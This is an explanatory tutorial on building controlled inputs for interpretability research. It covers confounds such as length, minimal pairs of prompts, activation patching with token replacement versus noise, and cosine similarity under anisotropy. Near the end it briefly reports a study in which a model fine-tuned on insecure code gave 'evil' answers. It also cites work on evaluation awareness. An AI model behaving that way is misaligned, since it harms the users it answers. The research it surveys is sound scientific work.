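# Constructing controlled inputs for studying what neural networks represent

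## What it means to control an input

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of numerical steps, and anyone who has the network can inspect the intermediate results. Interpretability researchers study these results to learn what the network represents. For example, they might ask whether some part of a language model's internal activity tracks the truth of a statement or the language of a text. Because the numbers are unlabeled, researchers work out what they stand for by running the network on chosen inputs and comparing the internal activity each one produces, much as a psychologist compares people's responses to different pictures.

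A *stimulus* is an input made or chosen for such an experiment. The *variable of interest* is the property whose effect on the network's internal activity the researcher wants to isolate. A *confound* is another property that changes with the variable of interest and could explain the same result.

The space of possible inputs is usually far too large to cover, so researchers have to choose which stimuli to test. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020), a paper on deep networks as models of human behavior, contrasts two ways of choosing them. A machine learning researcher might test a network on a representative sample, such as a collection of photos, while a cognitive scientist picks stimuli from the range where behavior is most sensitive to variation, or stimuli that reveal the most about the function under study. Work on controlled inputs applies the cognitive scientist's approach to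 neural networks.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on *tokens*, units of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A model looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. That vector is the token's *embedding*.

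A stack of *layers* then revises the vectors. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the standard design, in which each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the other from a feed-forward network, which processes each position on its own. The vector computed for one token position at one layer is a *hidden state*. The fairly small model used in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per hidden state, so a twenty-token prompt yields 720 hidden states, containing about 1.8 million numbers in total.

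Attention lets each position draw on itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. If a researcher changes the fifth token of a prompt, the hidden states at the first four positions stay the same, while any hidden state from the fifth position onward may change.

Two techniques for studying hidden states are common. One is the *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives its linear form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are weights learned from labeled examples, and g turns the result into a class or a probability. A high score on new examples means that the property can be decoded from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it.

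*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with three runs of a model. In the first, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and the researcher saves the hidden states. In the second, "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that hidden state was enough to cause the change. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else.

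### What a difference between two inputs shows

When a network's weights are frozen, each hidden state is a fixed function of the input. We write h(v, w) for the hidden state on an input whose variable of interest, V, has the value v and whose other properties, grouped as W, have the value w. If two inputs differ only in V, then the change in V causes any difference between h(v, w) and h(v′, w).

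In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) applied this reasoning to arithmetic word problems by making ten copies of a problem that differed only in the last digit of one number. Two inputs that differ in one chosen respect form a *minimal pair*. The copies matched token for token everywhere else, so any difference in a later hidden state had to come from the digit. The hidden states did differ at the last token of the prompt. A probe that compared each copy with the average of its family recovered the digit in 79% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. An ordinary probe, which gets one prompt at a time, recovered it in at most 52% of cases, even after 45,000 training questions. The digit was therefore present in the representation despite the ordinary probe's low score, which researchers often take to mean that a property is missing, according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review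 of the method.

Now suppose that the two inputs differ in W as well. The measured difference splits into two parts:

h(v′, w′) − h(v, w) = [h(v′, w′) − h(v, w′)] + [h(v, w′) − h(v, w)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing V, and the second is the effect of changing W. The experiment measures only their sum, and either effect could be zero. More pairs of the same kind don't help separate the two effects, because they also lack the combinations (v, w′) and (v′, w). An input with either combination would help, so some studies use a *crossed design*, a stimulus set in which every combination occurs.

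Truth can be confounded with length. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell 100 true statements from 100 false ones. True statements often need a qualification. For example, "Most swans are white, but the Australian black swan is not" is longer than "All swans are white". If 80 of the true statements and 20 of the false ones have more than ten words, the rule "more than ten words means true" is right 160 times out of 200. If the hidden states contain some information about length, the probe can learn that rule and score 80% without detecting truth. It will score 80% again on new statements from the same source, so the usual test on held-out data won't reveal the problem. The score drops to 50% only when the researcher tests on statements where the true and false ones are equally likely to exceed ten words.

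Truth and writing style may be confounded in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, each with a truthful answer and a false one that reflects a common misconception. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart from their sentence embeddings, single vectors that a separate network computes for whole texts. Its AUC was 0.731, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Marín attributes this result to writing style, because the truthful answers are longer and hedged while the false ones are short and flat. Marín infers this from how the answers look, and a rerun on answers of equal length would settle it. For a new dataset of 212 answer pairs, Marín limited the difference in length within each pair to 20%. The correct answers averaged 55.6 words and the false ones 57.3.

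Length can also be a confound outside TruthfulQA. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple measures of answer length can rival elaborate methods for detecting a model's factual errors. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, began with test questions whose median length was 248 characters and user requests whose median was 113. The way a dataset is constructed can also introduce the confound. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), harder statements are longer, and the authors concede that they cannot rule out an effect of length.

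A confound may explain only part of a result, and that part can sometimes be measured. Di Cicco trained a probe to predict, from the hidden state at the last prompt token, whether the code a model was about to write would pass its tests. On 444 programming tasks the probe reached an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so part of the probe's score could have come from length. Di Cicco then fitted each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state to prompt length with a straight line, subtracted the fit and retrained the probe on what remained. It still reached 0.842. A straight line can miss a curved relationship, but more flexible models that used length alone did no better than 0.657, so leftover traces of length cannot account for the result. Task difficulty could still be a confound, because the tasks ranged from easy to hard and a probe that picked up difficulty would also predict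 success.

This kind of subtraction fails when two properties always vary together. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes trained on examples in which the true answer was always the one the instructions prescribed. A probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would both pass every test on such data, so telling them apart requires examples where the two answers differ.

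The same reasoning applies to activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that "The Colosseum is in" is an English phrase, a statement about a location, and a mention of a particular landmark. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where the model stores the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it handles the landmark. Holding a property constant across the two prompts removes it as a confound, but also keeps patching from finding the components that process it. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not reveal a component that registers that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

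### Fixing the input or fixing the similarity

All of these studies control inputs by *fixing the input difference*. The researcher decides how the inputs differ, then measures the size of the resulting change inside the network. That change may be large or, as with Merin's digits, so small that an ordinary probe misses it.

A researcher can also control inputs by fixing their *representational similarity*, a number that measures how alike the hidden states for two inputs are. One example is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. The researcher first chooses a value or an interval for this number, then looks for pairs of inputs whose similarity matches it. The particular words or images are of secondary interest.

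Researchers need to control how similar inputs are when their hypothesis is about similarity itself. One theory of memory, the nonmonotonic plasticity hypothesis, holds that learning two things together pushes their representations apart if they overlapped moderately beforehand, pulls them together if they overlapped strongly, and leaves them unchanged if they hardly overlapped. Testing this hypothesis requires pairs at every degree of overlap. Wammes, Norman and Turk-Browne (2022), in *Increasing stimulus similarity drives nonmonotonic representational change in hippocampus*, made pairs of images at eight levels of similarity inside a vision network and showed them to people in a brain scanner. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, adapted the design to language models. They divided the range of cosine similarity from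 0.1 to 0.95 into steps of 0.05 and searched for pairs of tokens within each step.

A prescribed similarity holds only for the model and layer where the researcher measured it, so Kolling and colleagues had to build a separate set of pairs for each of their six models. The inputs can also still differ in other ways. If pairs with a similarity of 0.8 contained rarer words than pairs with a similarity of 0.3, for example, word frequency would be confounded with similarity, just as length was with truth.

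### Editing, selecting and optimizing

Researchers get their stimuli in three ways. *Editing* starts from an existing input and changes part of it. The person or program making the edit must know which change will alter only the variable of interest. This is hard even when replacing a single name, because if the new landmark takes two tokens where "Colosseum" took four, every later token shifts two positions earlier. Editing works well for controlling how inputs differ, since a person can see what changed. It is of little use for producing a prescribed similarity between hidden states, because nobody can predict their cosine similarity from the wording of two prompts.

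*Selecting* needs a large pool and a way to measure every candidate in it. Kolling and colleagues drew 1,000 tokens at random from a model's vocabulary, which gives about a million pairs, and picked pairs that met two requirements at once. The method only requires running the network, but the pool may contain few or no examples of a rare combination.

*Optimizing* requires a score that measures how close a stimulus is to what the researcher wants, and a procedure for improving the stimulus step by step. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), a study of images that two vision models classify differently, explains that a researcher with such a score can either select high-scoring images from large collections or, more flexibly, synthesize them by optimizing. The usual procedure follows the *gradient*, which measures how much a slight change to each number in the input would change the score. This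 requires every step from stimulus to score to be differentiable. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), which optimized pictures of faces described by 398 numbers, those steps are the program that draws the picture, the models, and the score. If one of them is not differentiable, the paper suggests evolutionary search, which varies the stimuli and keeps the best.

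Text is harder to control than images because a token can only be replaced with another token, whereas a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The gradient predicts the effect of small changes well, but it is unreliable for changes as large as replacing a token. Researchers can therefore use it to choose which replacements to try, but they have to run the model on each one to see its effect.

### Why a network permits more control than a brain

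Experimenters controlled stimuli for people and animals, under much worse conditions, long before they did so for networks. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists advantages of studying an artificial network. Researchers can record every neuron for any number of stimuli, without recording noise or fatigue, and return later to the same unchanged neurons. Other laboratories can study the identical network. Overwriting internal activity, as patching requires, is trivial. Kolling and colleagues add that measuring how a new association competes with existing ones requires access to all the competing representations, which no brain recording offers.

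Wammes and colleagues compared the intended similarities between images with the actual similarities measured in a network and in people. In the highest four layers of the network that generated the images, the two agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.97 or more. People who sorted the images by eye also largely followed the intended order. In the brain scans, the average correlation with the intended similarity was 0.18 in one high-level visual area, the lateral occipital cortex, and 0.13 in another, the parahippocampal cortex. No other region showed a reliable positive relation. Some of the gap between the network and the brain scans must come from scanner noise and some from real differences between the network and the visual system, but the correlations don't show how much each contributes.

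Wammes and colleagues used an artificial network to optimize their stimuli because a brain has no accessible gradients, so nobody can compute how a neuron's response would change with each pixel of a picture. Anyone optimizing stimuli for a brain must therefore optimize them for a stand-in. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* objects that the resulting stimulus may contain features that drive the artificial neurons but do not help cause the biological neurons' response. Optimizing directly for the network under study avoids this problem but requires access to its weights. Marín notes that outsiders generally have no access to the internals of models that companies offer only through a commercial interface.

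## Minimal pairs of prompts

The simplest way to edit a prompt is to change one word, so that the two versions form a minimal pair. Linguists used such pairs long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In phonology, the study of speech sounds, "pat" and "bat" are a minimal pair because they differ only in their first sound. English speakers hear two different words, so the contrast between p and b must distinguish words in English. Syntacticians do the same with sentences. "The teacher is good" is acceptable English but "The teacher are good" is not, and the form of the verb must be the reason because nothing else differs.

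A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, which makes the same comparison possible. The usual score for a sentence with tokens x₁ to xₙ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

score(x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The model passes on a pair if it scores the grammatical sentence higher than the ungrammatical one. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a multilingual collection of such pairs, traces this test to 2016 work by Linzen and colleagues. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) then automatically generated large numbers of pairs covering subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that need a negative context. An LSTM, a type of network common at the time, did poorly on many constructions and far worse than human participants. *BLiMP* (2019) extended the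 approach to 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. Linguists wrote the sentence templates, and crowdworkers checked the results. Chinese, Japanese and Russian versions followed.

All of these tests measure only the model's output. Interpretability researchers also compare hidden states, which requires pairs that meet stricter conditions.

### What counts as one difference

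*Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021) defines a minimal pair as two sentences that differ in acceptability but match in structure and vocabulary. More generally, two inputs form a minimal pair for a variable V if they differ in V but match in every other property that could affect the measurement. In the notation of the previous section, w equals w′, so the term for the effect of W is zero.

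This definition concerns the properties of the inputs rather than their text. The usual method of swapping one word may not satisfy it, because a single swap can easily change several properties at once.

Replacing a word may change the number of tokens, which shifts every later position and changes the number of terms in the sentence score. Each term is a log-probability, so it is zero or negative, and a word with more tokens tends to lower the score regardless of its meaning. Because tokenizers differ, a pair may be minimal for one model and not for another. Katz (2026) notes in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that a model divides probability among variants of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", and that prompts need leading spaces that match natural tokenization.

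The new word may also be rarer than the one it replaces. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) lists word frequency and length as properties that pairs must control. Frequency affects results. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) found that models which handle agreement well on a few hand-picked verbs still struggle with unlikely verbs.

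Plausibility is a third property that a swap can change. "The chef tasted the soup" is ordinary, but "The chef tasted the ladder" is absurd, so a difference in hidden states could reflect either the noun or the absurdity. Using two equally absurd sentences would remove this confound, though the results might not carry over to ordinary text. Implausible sentences are common in BLiMP, according to the 2023 paper, because its templates combine words with little regard for meaning.

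The hardest case is a swap that requires a later word to change too. Suppose the variable of interest is whether the subject is singular or plural. Changing "teacher" to "teachers" in "The teacher is good" makes the sentence ungrammatical. Changing "is" to "are" fixes the grammar, but the hidden states from the verb onward then reflect two edits. To avoid this, the researcher can end the prompt before the verb or use a verb form that works with both subjects, as in "The teacher slept" and "The teachers slept".

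No two words differ in exactly one property. The Colosseum and the Louvre are in different cities, but they also differ in age, purpose and fame. Researchers therefore use many pairs, chosen so that the property being studied differs in the same way in every pair while the incidental differences vary. Averaging over the pairs then removes most of the effect of the incidental differences, unless one of them always accompanies the difference being studied.

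### Building a set of pairs

Researchers usually build a minimal pair from a *template*, a sentence with empty slots. The much-studied task of indirect object identification uses the template "When [A] and [B] went to the [place], [A] gave a [thing] to", and the correct continuation is B. With John, Mary, an office and a book, the prompt becomes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives the other prompt in the pair, and the correct continuation becomes "John".

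Each word that fills a slot should be a single token in the tokenizer of the model under study. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) used only single-token names for indirect objects. One of their arithmetic tasks used numbers up to 250 for addition and subtraction but only up to 23 for multiplication, because the tokenizer splits large numbers. Another task used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 45. For this task they kept only years that the tokenizer splits into two pairs of digits, so that "45" had its own token position.

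After filling the slots, the researcher runs the tokenizer on both prompts to confirm that they have the same number of tokens and differ only at the intended positions. Two prompts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

The direction of the swap also needs balancing. If "Paris" were always the original answer and "Rome" always the replacement, a general preference for "Paris" would look like an effect of the edit. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and used every pair in both directions. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026), a test of whether models understand the meaning of grammatical constructions, controls for preferences for both particular names and their order. After a sentence such as "Anna bought Ben a gift", the model has to prefer "The one who gave the gift is Anna" to "The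 one who gave the gift is Ben". A version with the names exchanged keeps a preference for one name from raising the score, and a matching question about who received the gift keeps a preference for whichever name came first from raising it. Ordinary nouns have their own associations ("teacher" occurs with "teach" much more often than with "learn"), so Oba and Sugawara also made versions with first names and with labels such as "Name B".

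Finally, researchers have to check that each pair works for both readers and the model. In *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian counterpart of BLiMP, annotators rejected pairs that were implausible, changed more than one feature or contained two grammatical sentences. Oba and Sugawara asked native speakers to judge 896 of their items, and the majority chose the intended answer for 96.65%. The model needs a separate check because if it does not answer "Rome" to the Colosseum prompt, there is no knowledge of the answer to locate. In the arithmetic task, Zhang and Nanda discarded every prompt on which the model's top answer was wrong. On the factual pairs, GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49%, which is high for a choice among about 50,000 tokens.

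### Why activation patching needs pairs

In activation patching, the *clean* prompt is the one whose answer researchers want to explain, and the *corrupted* prompt is an altered version of it. If the two have different lengths, the seventh token may be the landmark in one and the word "is" in the other, so a hidden state copied between them ends up in the wrong place.

The corrupted prompt also supplies a second answer, which makes the effect easier to measure. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score, its *logit*. For the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the *logit difference* LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda express the effect of a patch as

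(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Part of a model might raise the logits of all city names equally. This would raise the probability of "Paris" without having anything to do with the Eiffel Tower, but it would leave the logit difference unchanged.

A pair of prompts allows patching in two directions, and Heimersheim and Nanda show that these can give different results. Copying clean hidden states into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted states into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. If a component C produces the answer only when components A and B both have their clean values, the first test misses A, because restoring A alone leaves B corrupted. The second test finds A, because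 corrupting it alone breaks the answer. If instead either A or B is enough for C, the first test finds A and the second misses it.

### Replacing a token or adding noise

Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, such as those for "Eiffel Tower". They then don't need to find a second landmark with the same number of tokens. Meng and colleagues relied on this method in 2022 for their influential claim that GPT-style models retrieve facts mainly in the feed-forward networks of their early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

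Zhang and Nanda repeated this experiment on GPT-2 XL with both methods. They set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, as in the original work, and patched five neighboring layers at a time. The effect of patching had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with token replacement. When they varied the number of patched layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

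In the indirect object task, they patched GPT-2 small's *attention heads*, the units that carry out attention in parallel within each layer. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Noise and replacement led to different sets of important heads under all three measures of the effect. Under two of them, noise made a head that helps with the task appear to harm it.

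The results on the other tasks were mixed:

- In the task with years, each method identified five heads as helpful by the logit difference, with three in common. Earlier and more elaborate studies had already found four of the five heads from token replacement, but only two of those from noise. Noise also marked three heads as harmful, while replacement marked none.
- In a task about completing the documentation of a Python function, noise gave a longer and less consistent list of heads. Both methods found the two heads that move the answer into place.
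- In addition and subtraction with the larger model GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peaks, by a factor of up to four. In multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

Noise therefore doesn't exaggerate every result, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the findings based on it are illusory. They attribute the disagreement to noise taking the model outside its usual operation. During training, the first layer receives only vectors from the embedding table. A vector with large random numbers added is not in that table, so the layers that follow have to process something they never encountered.

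The indirect object task provides some evidence for this explanation. GPT-2 small contains "name mover" heads, which attend to a name earlier in the prompt and copy it to the output. On 500 clean prompts, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After token replacement, they attended in the same way to the other name, which was now the correct answer. After noise was added, they placed 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. The noise had removed the information about which name to copy and had also disturbed the copying mechanism.

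A second experiment gave a similar result. Another group of heads normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Restoring the clean values of these heads brought the normalized logit difference back to 1.04 after token replacement, a full recovery, but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in a small model. They recommend replacing tokens wherever possible and using noise only when no suitable partner of equal length exists. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that if the noise is slightly too weak, the model can still recover the correct answer, so the corruption fails.

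### Different corrupted prompts for one clean prompt

Patching misses whatever the two prompts share, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. In one example from Heimersheim and Nanda, both prompts mention the Colosseum, but the correct completion is its city in one and its country in the other. Patching between them shows where the model selects which fact about the landmark to retrieve.

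They also work through the possibilities for the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", whose answer is "Mary". The table lists only the names, in order.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | the correct name and its position |
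| Mary and John … Mary | John | the correct name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | none | whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | none | all the components the task involves |

The prompts in the second and third rows differ only in the order of the first two names. The correct name comes second in the clean prompt and in the third row, but first in the second row. A head that matters for the corrupted prompt in the second row but not for the one in the third is therefore likely to carry the position of the name.

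When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name, patching identified at most one of the three known name mover heads. When they corrupted the other two names and left the repetition in place, it identified all three in five out of six combinations of corruption method and measure. A researcher who ran only the first version might have concluded that two of the heads had no part in the task.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with prompts that differ slightly, because small differences show what each component responds to. To confirm that a set of components explains a behavior, they recommend prompts that vary everything the explanation involves. The researcher then corrupts all the other components and checks that the behavior persists.

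### Matching in practice and what it costs

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) shows one way to build a control when exact matching is difficult. It adapts the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. Each prompt redefines a familiar word. For example, a prompt might say that "doctor" means "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning favors "hospital". The control prompt replaces "doctor" in both places with a neutral word such as "class" and keeps the same two possible answers. The model's preference for "forest" over "hospital" is measured as a difference in log-probability. Interference is how much smaller that preference is with "doctor" than with the neutral word.

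No single neutral word suits every item. "Thing" and "object" have little meaning in most prompts but would be sensible answers in some. Wang therefore screened a pool of six to eight neutral words for each item and averaged over six of them. For "doctor", the interference in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was 8.75 with "class" as the only neutral word and 8.61 when averaged over the six. Across 176 items and four ways of wording the definition, the average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71.

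The two candidate answers were single tokens whenever possible. Where they were not, Wang entered the difference in their token counts into a regression as a covariate, a variable whose effect the analysis estimates separately from the others. Its estimated effect on interference was −0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.46 to 0.31, so there was no sign that token count mattered. Word frequency did matter, with an estimate of 0.65. Because these covariates describe the answers, they don't adjust for differences between "doctor" and its neutral replacements. The main protection against those differences is averaging over several replacement words.

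A covariate cannot correct for misaligned positions, so Wang applied stricter rules to the patching experiments. The experiments used only items that redefine a word as its opposite, such as "small means big". The familiar word and both answers had to be single tokens, and the two prompts had to have equal length. The model also had to show positive interference on the item, since otherwise there would be nothing to restore. Wang used up to 32 of the 80 items per model. Four of the five models reached that limit, but Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had only 14 usable items.

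Because the prompts are aligned, the hidden state of "big" in "small means big" can be compared between the conflict prompt and the control prompt. The token is the same in both, so any difference must come from the context. Patching only the two positions where the words differ restored 59% to 89% of the lost preference, depending on the model. Also patching the hidden state of "big" raised this to 92% to 106%.

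Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, matched recordings instead of written words. They studied models that take a recording as input and answer questions about it in text, in this case whether the speaker sounds happy, sad, angry or neutral. To test which parts of a hidden state affect the answer, they replaced those parts with values from a second recording of the same speaker saying the same words with a different emotion. In CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech, 866 of the 1,014 test recordings had such a partner. In a second collection, VESUS, only 474 of 1,000 did.

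Even these pairs differ in more than emotion. In CREMA-D, angry recordings are on average 13.7 decibels louder than sad ones, and loudness alone separates the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. As with the plural subject and its verb, changing one property also changes another, and here loudness may be part of what makes a voice sound angry. Close matching also makes the hidden states more alike, so swapping them changes less. In the six cases where Peng and Nuchged could compare, one type of swap was 40% to 98% as large as with recordings from different speakers. If a swap has no effect, it may have been too small to have one, and the researcher has to rule this out separately.

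Losing items makes the sample smaller, so estimates are less precise, and the remaining items may not be typical. Tokenizers tend to give single tokens to common words, so a rule that allows only single tokens favors common names and nouns. Dropping prompts that the model gets wrong leaves the easier ones, and requiring positive interference leaves items already known to show the effect. Wang's patching results therefore describe how to restore the right answer where interference occurred, but provide little evidence about items without interference.

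### Whether results on pairs predict other behavior

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, raise a more general objection. Researchers use a minimal pair to test which of two finished texts a model gives the higher probability. In normal use the model writes its own text, and it might never write anything like either of the two, so its preference between them may be a poor guide to what it does.

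Vamvas and Sennrich used minimal pairs to test two claims they had good reason to think were false. The first was that systems translating from English into German often replace nouns with the vague word "Ding" ("thing"). The second was that these systems often use the genitive after prepositions that require the dative, a mistake people make when trying to sound correct. Both errors are very rare in actual machine translations. For comparison, Vamvas and Sennrich also tested two errors that such systems are known to make: dropping the negative prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause.

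Each pair consists of a human translation and a copy with the error inserted. A second set of pairs was made the same way from the translations of commercial systems. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which a small translation model, trained on the output of a larger one, preferred the correct version.

| Error | Human translations | Machine translations |
|---|---|---|
| "Ding" in place of a noun | 94.7 | 98.7 |
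| Wrong genitive | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Missing "un-" | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Missing clause | 71.3 | 86.3 |

When the model translates freely, it does not make errors at the rates the first column suggests at face value, which are about one in twenty for wrongly using "Ding" and about one in eleven for using the wrong genitive.

One of their examples shows how the false result arises. The English sentence is "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment." The model's own translation scores −0.09 per token. The human translation is correct but uses less expected words for "committee" and "appointment", and scores −3.61. Replacing its word for "appointment" with "Ding" raises the score to −2.34, so the model appears to favor the error. When the test starts from a machine translation instead, the correct version scores −0.09 and the version with "Ding" scores −1.25. In the first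 comparison, "Ding" scored higher only than an unusual word that the model would not have produced anyway.

Vamvas and Sennrich therefore recommend building pairs from machine-generated text when the aim is to predict what a model will write. In their tests, this nearly eliminated the false results, while the two real errors still showed up. It also left fewer pairs, because machine translations often avoid the construction in question and Vamvas and Sennrich dropped translations they could not check automatically. The number of pairs fell from 3,404 to 635 for the genitive and from 31,978 to 6,701 for subject-verb agreement.

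The size of the problem depends on the model. A stronger group of translation models preferred the correct version in 99.8% of the human-written "Ding" pairs, which leaves almost no false results, but in only 94.2% of the genitive pairs. Vamvas and Sennrich also consider human-written pairs useful for showing how a model handles text it would not produce itself. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* makes a similar distinction. The models in that study made agreement errors with unlikely verbs, but they seldom chose those verbs, so they still produced correct verb forms with high probability.

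The objection also applies to work on hidden states. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching supports conclusions only about the kind of prompt the researcher used. An attention head that distinguishes the two prompts in an artificial pair may do little when the model writes ordinary text, so a claim about how the model usually works also needs to be tested on ordinary text.

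## Measuring how similarly a model represents two inputs

The usual measure of representational similarity is *cosine similarity*. For two hidden states u and v, it is

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ = √(Σ uᵢ²) is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Doubling a vector's length doesn't change it.

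*Pearson correlation* is the same calculation after subtracting from each vector the average of its own numbers:

r(u, v) = cos(u − ū, v − v̄)

Here ū is the average of the numbers in u and is subtracted from each of them. If the numbers in each vector average zero, the two measures are equal.

Unlike cosine distance, Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between the two vectors) depends on their lengths, and this can reverse a result. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the hidden states of a Gemma 3 model trained on insecure code varied widely in length but hardly at all in direction. The correlation between distance and how "evil" the model's answers were had opposite signs for cosine and Euclidean distance, and the Euclidean distance mostly tracked length.

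### What all hidden states have in common

Suppose two inputs have the hidden states h₁ = (10, 1) and h₂ = (10, −1). Their cosine is (100 − 1)/101 ≈ 0.98, so they look almost identical. If the average hidden state over many inputs is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The large first coordinate almost completely determines the original cosine, even though it is the same for both inputs and so doesn't distinguish them.

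Researchers call this subtraction *centering*. Pearson correlation instead subtracts from each vector the mean of that vector's own entries. In the example, this leaves (4.5, −4.5) and (5.5, −5.5), which have a cosine of 1. The average used for centering also has to come from many inputs, because the average of just two vectors lies midway between them, and subtracting it gives a cosine of −1 for any two different vectors.

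Hidden states in language models often share a large component, a property known as *anisotropy*. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared random pairs of hidden states in 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. At the layers they focused on, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. In four of the five model families, the average rose quickly after the input, stayed high through the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last two layers. Where the average is 0.99, two hidden states with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are less alike than an average random pair.

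A short calculation shows how much the common component matters. Write each hidden state as the average vector m plus a deviation of length ρ‖m‖. If the deviations of two inputs are at right angles to m and to each other, so that the inputs share nothing beyond m, then

cos(h₁, h₂) = 1 / (1 + ρ²)

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports this ratio for GPT-2, using one average hidden state per vocabulary token. The ratio is about 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last layer. For tokens that are equally unrelated in all these layers, the formula then gives a cosine of 0.61 in the early and middle layers and 0.92 in the last.

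Even after centering, a few coordinates that vary far more than the rest can dominate the cosine similarity. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, computed a "negation direction" for each of four languages by averaging the difference between the hidden states of negated sentences and their positive counterparts. Taking differences cancels any constant component, just as centering does. Even so, a single coordinate in Gemma-3-4B accounted for 86% to 93% of each direction's squared length. Setting that coordinate to zero lowered the average cosine between languages from 0.96 to 0.64.

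The coordinate in Gemma-3-4B seems to have no role in negation. Adding or subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of the model's translations about equally often with and without the coordinate. A similar coordinate in the smaller Gemma-3-1B had the opposite effect on the cosine. Removing it raised the cosine from 0.54 to 0.64, because the coordinate was large in some languages and small in others. In the Qwen and Llama models, removing the largest coordinate changed the average cosine by at most 0.002. With the coordinate included, Gemma-3-4B appeared to represent negation much more uniformly across languages than Qwen3-4B, at 0.96 against 0.68, but it scored slightly lower than Qwen3-4B after the correction.

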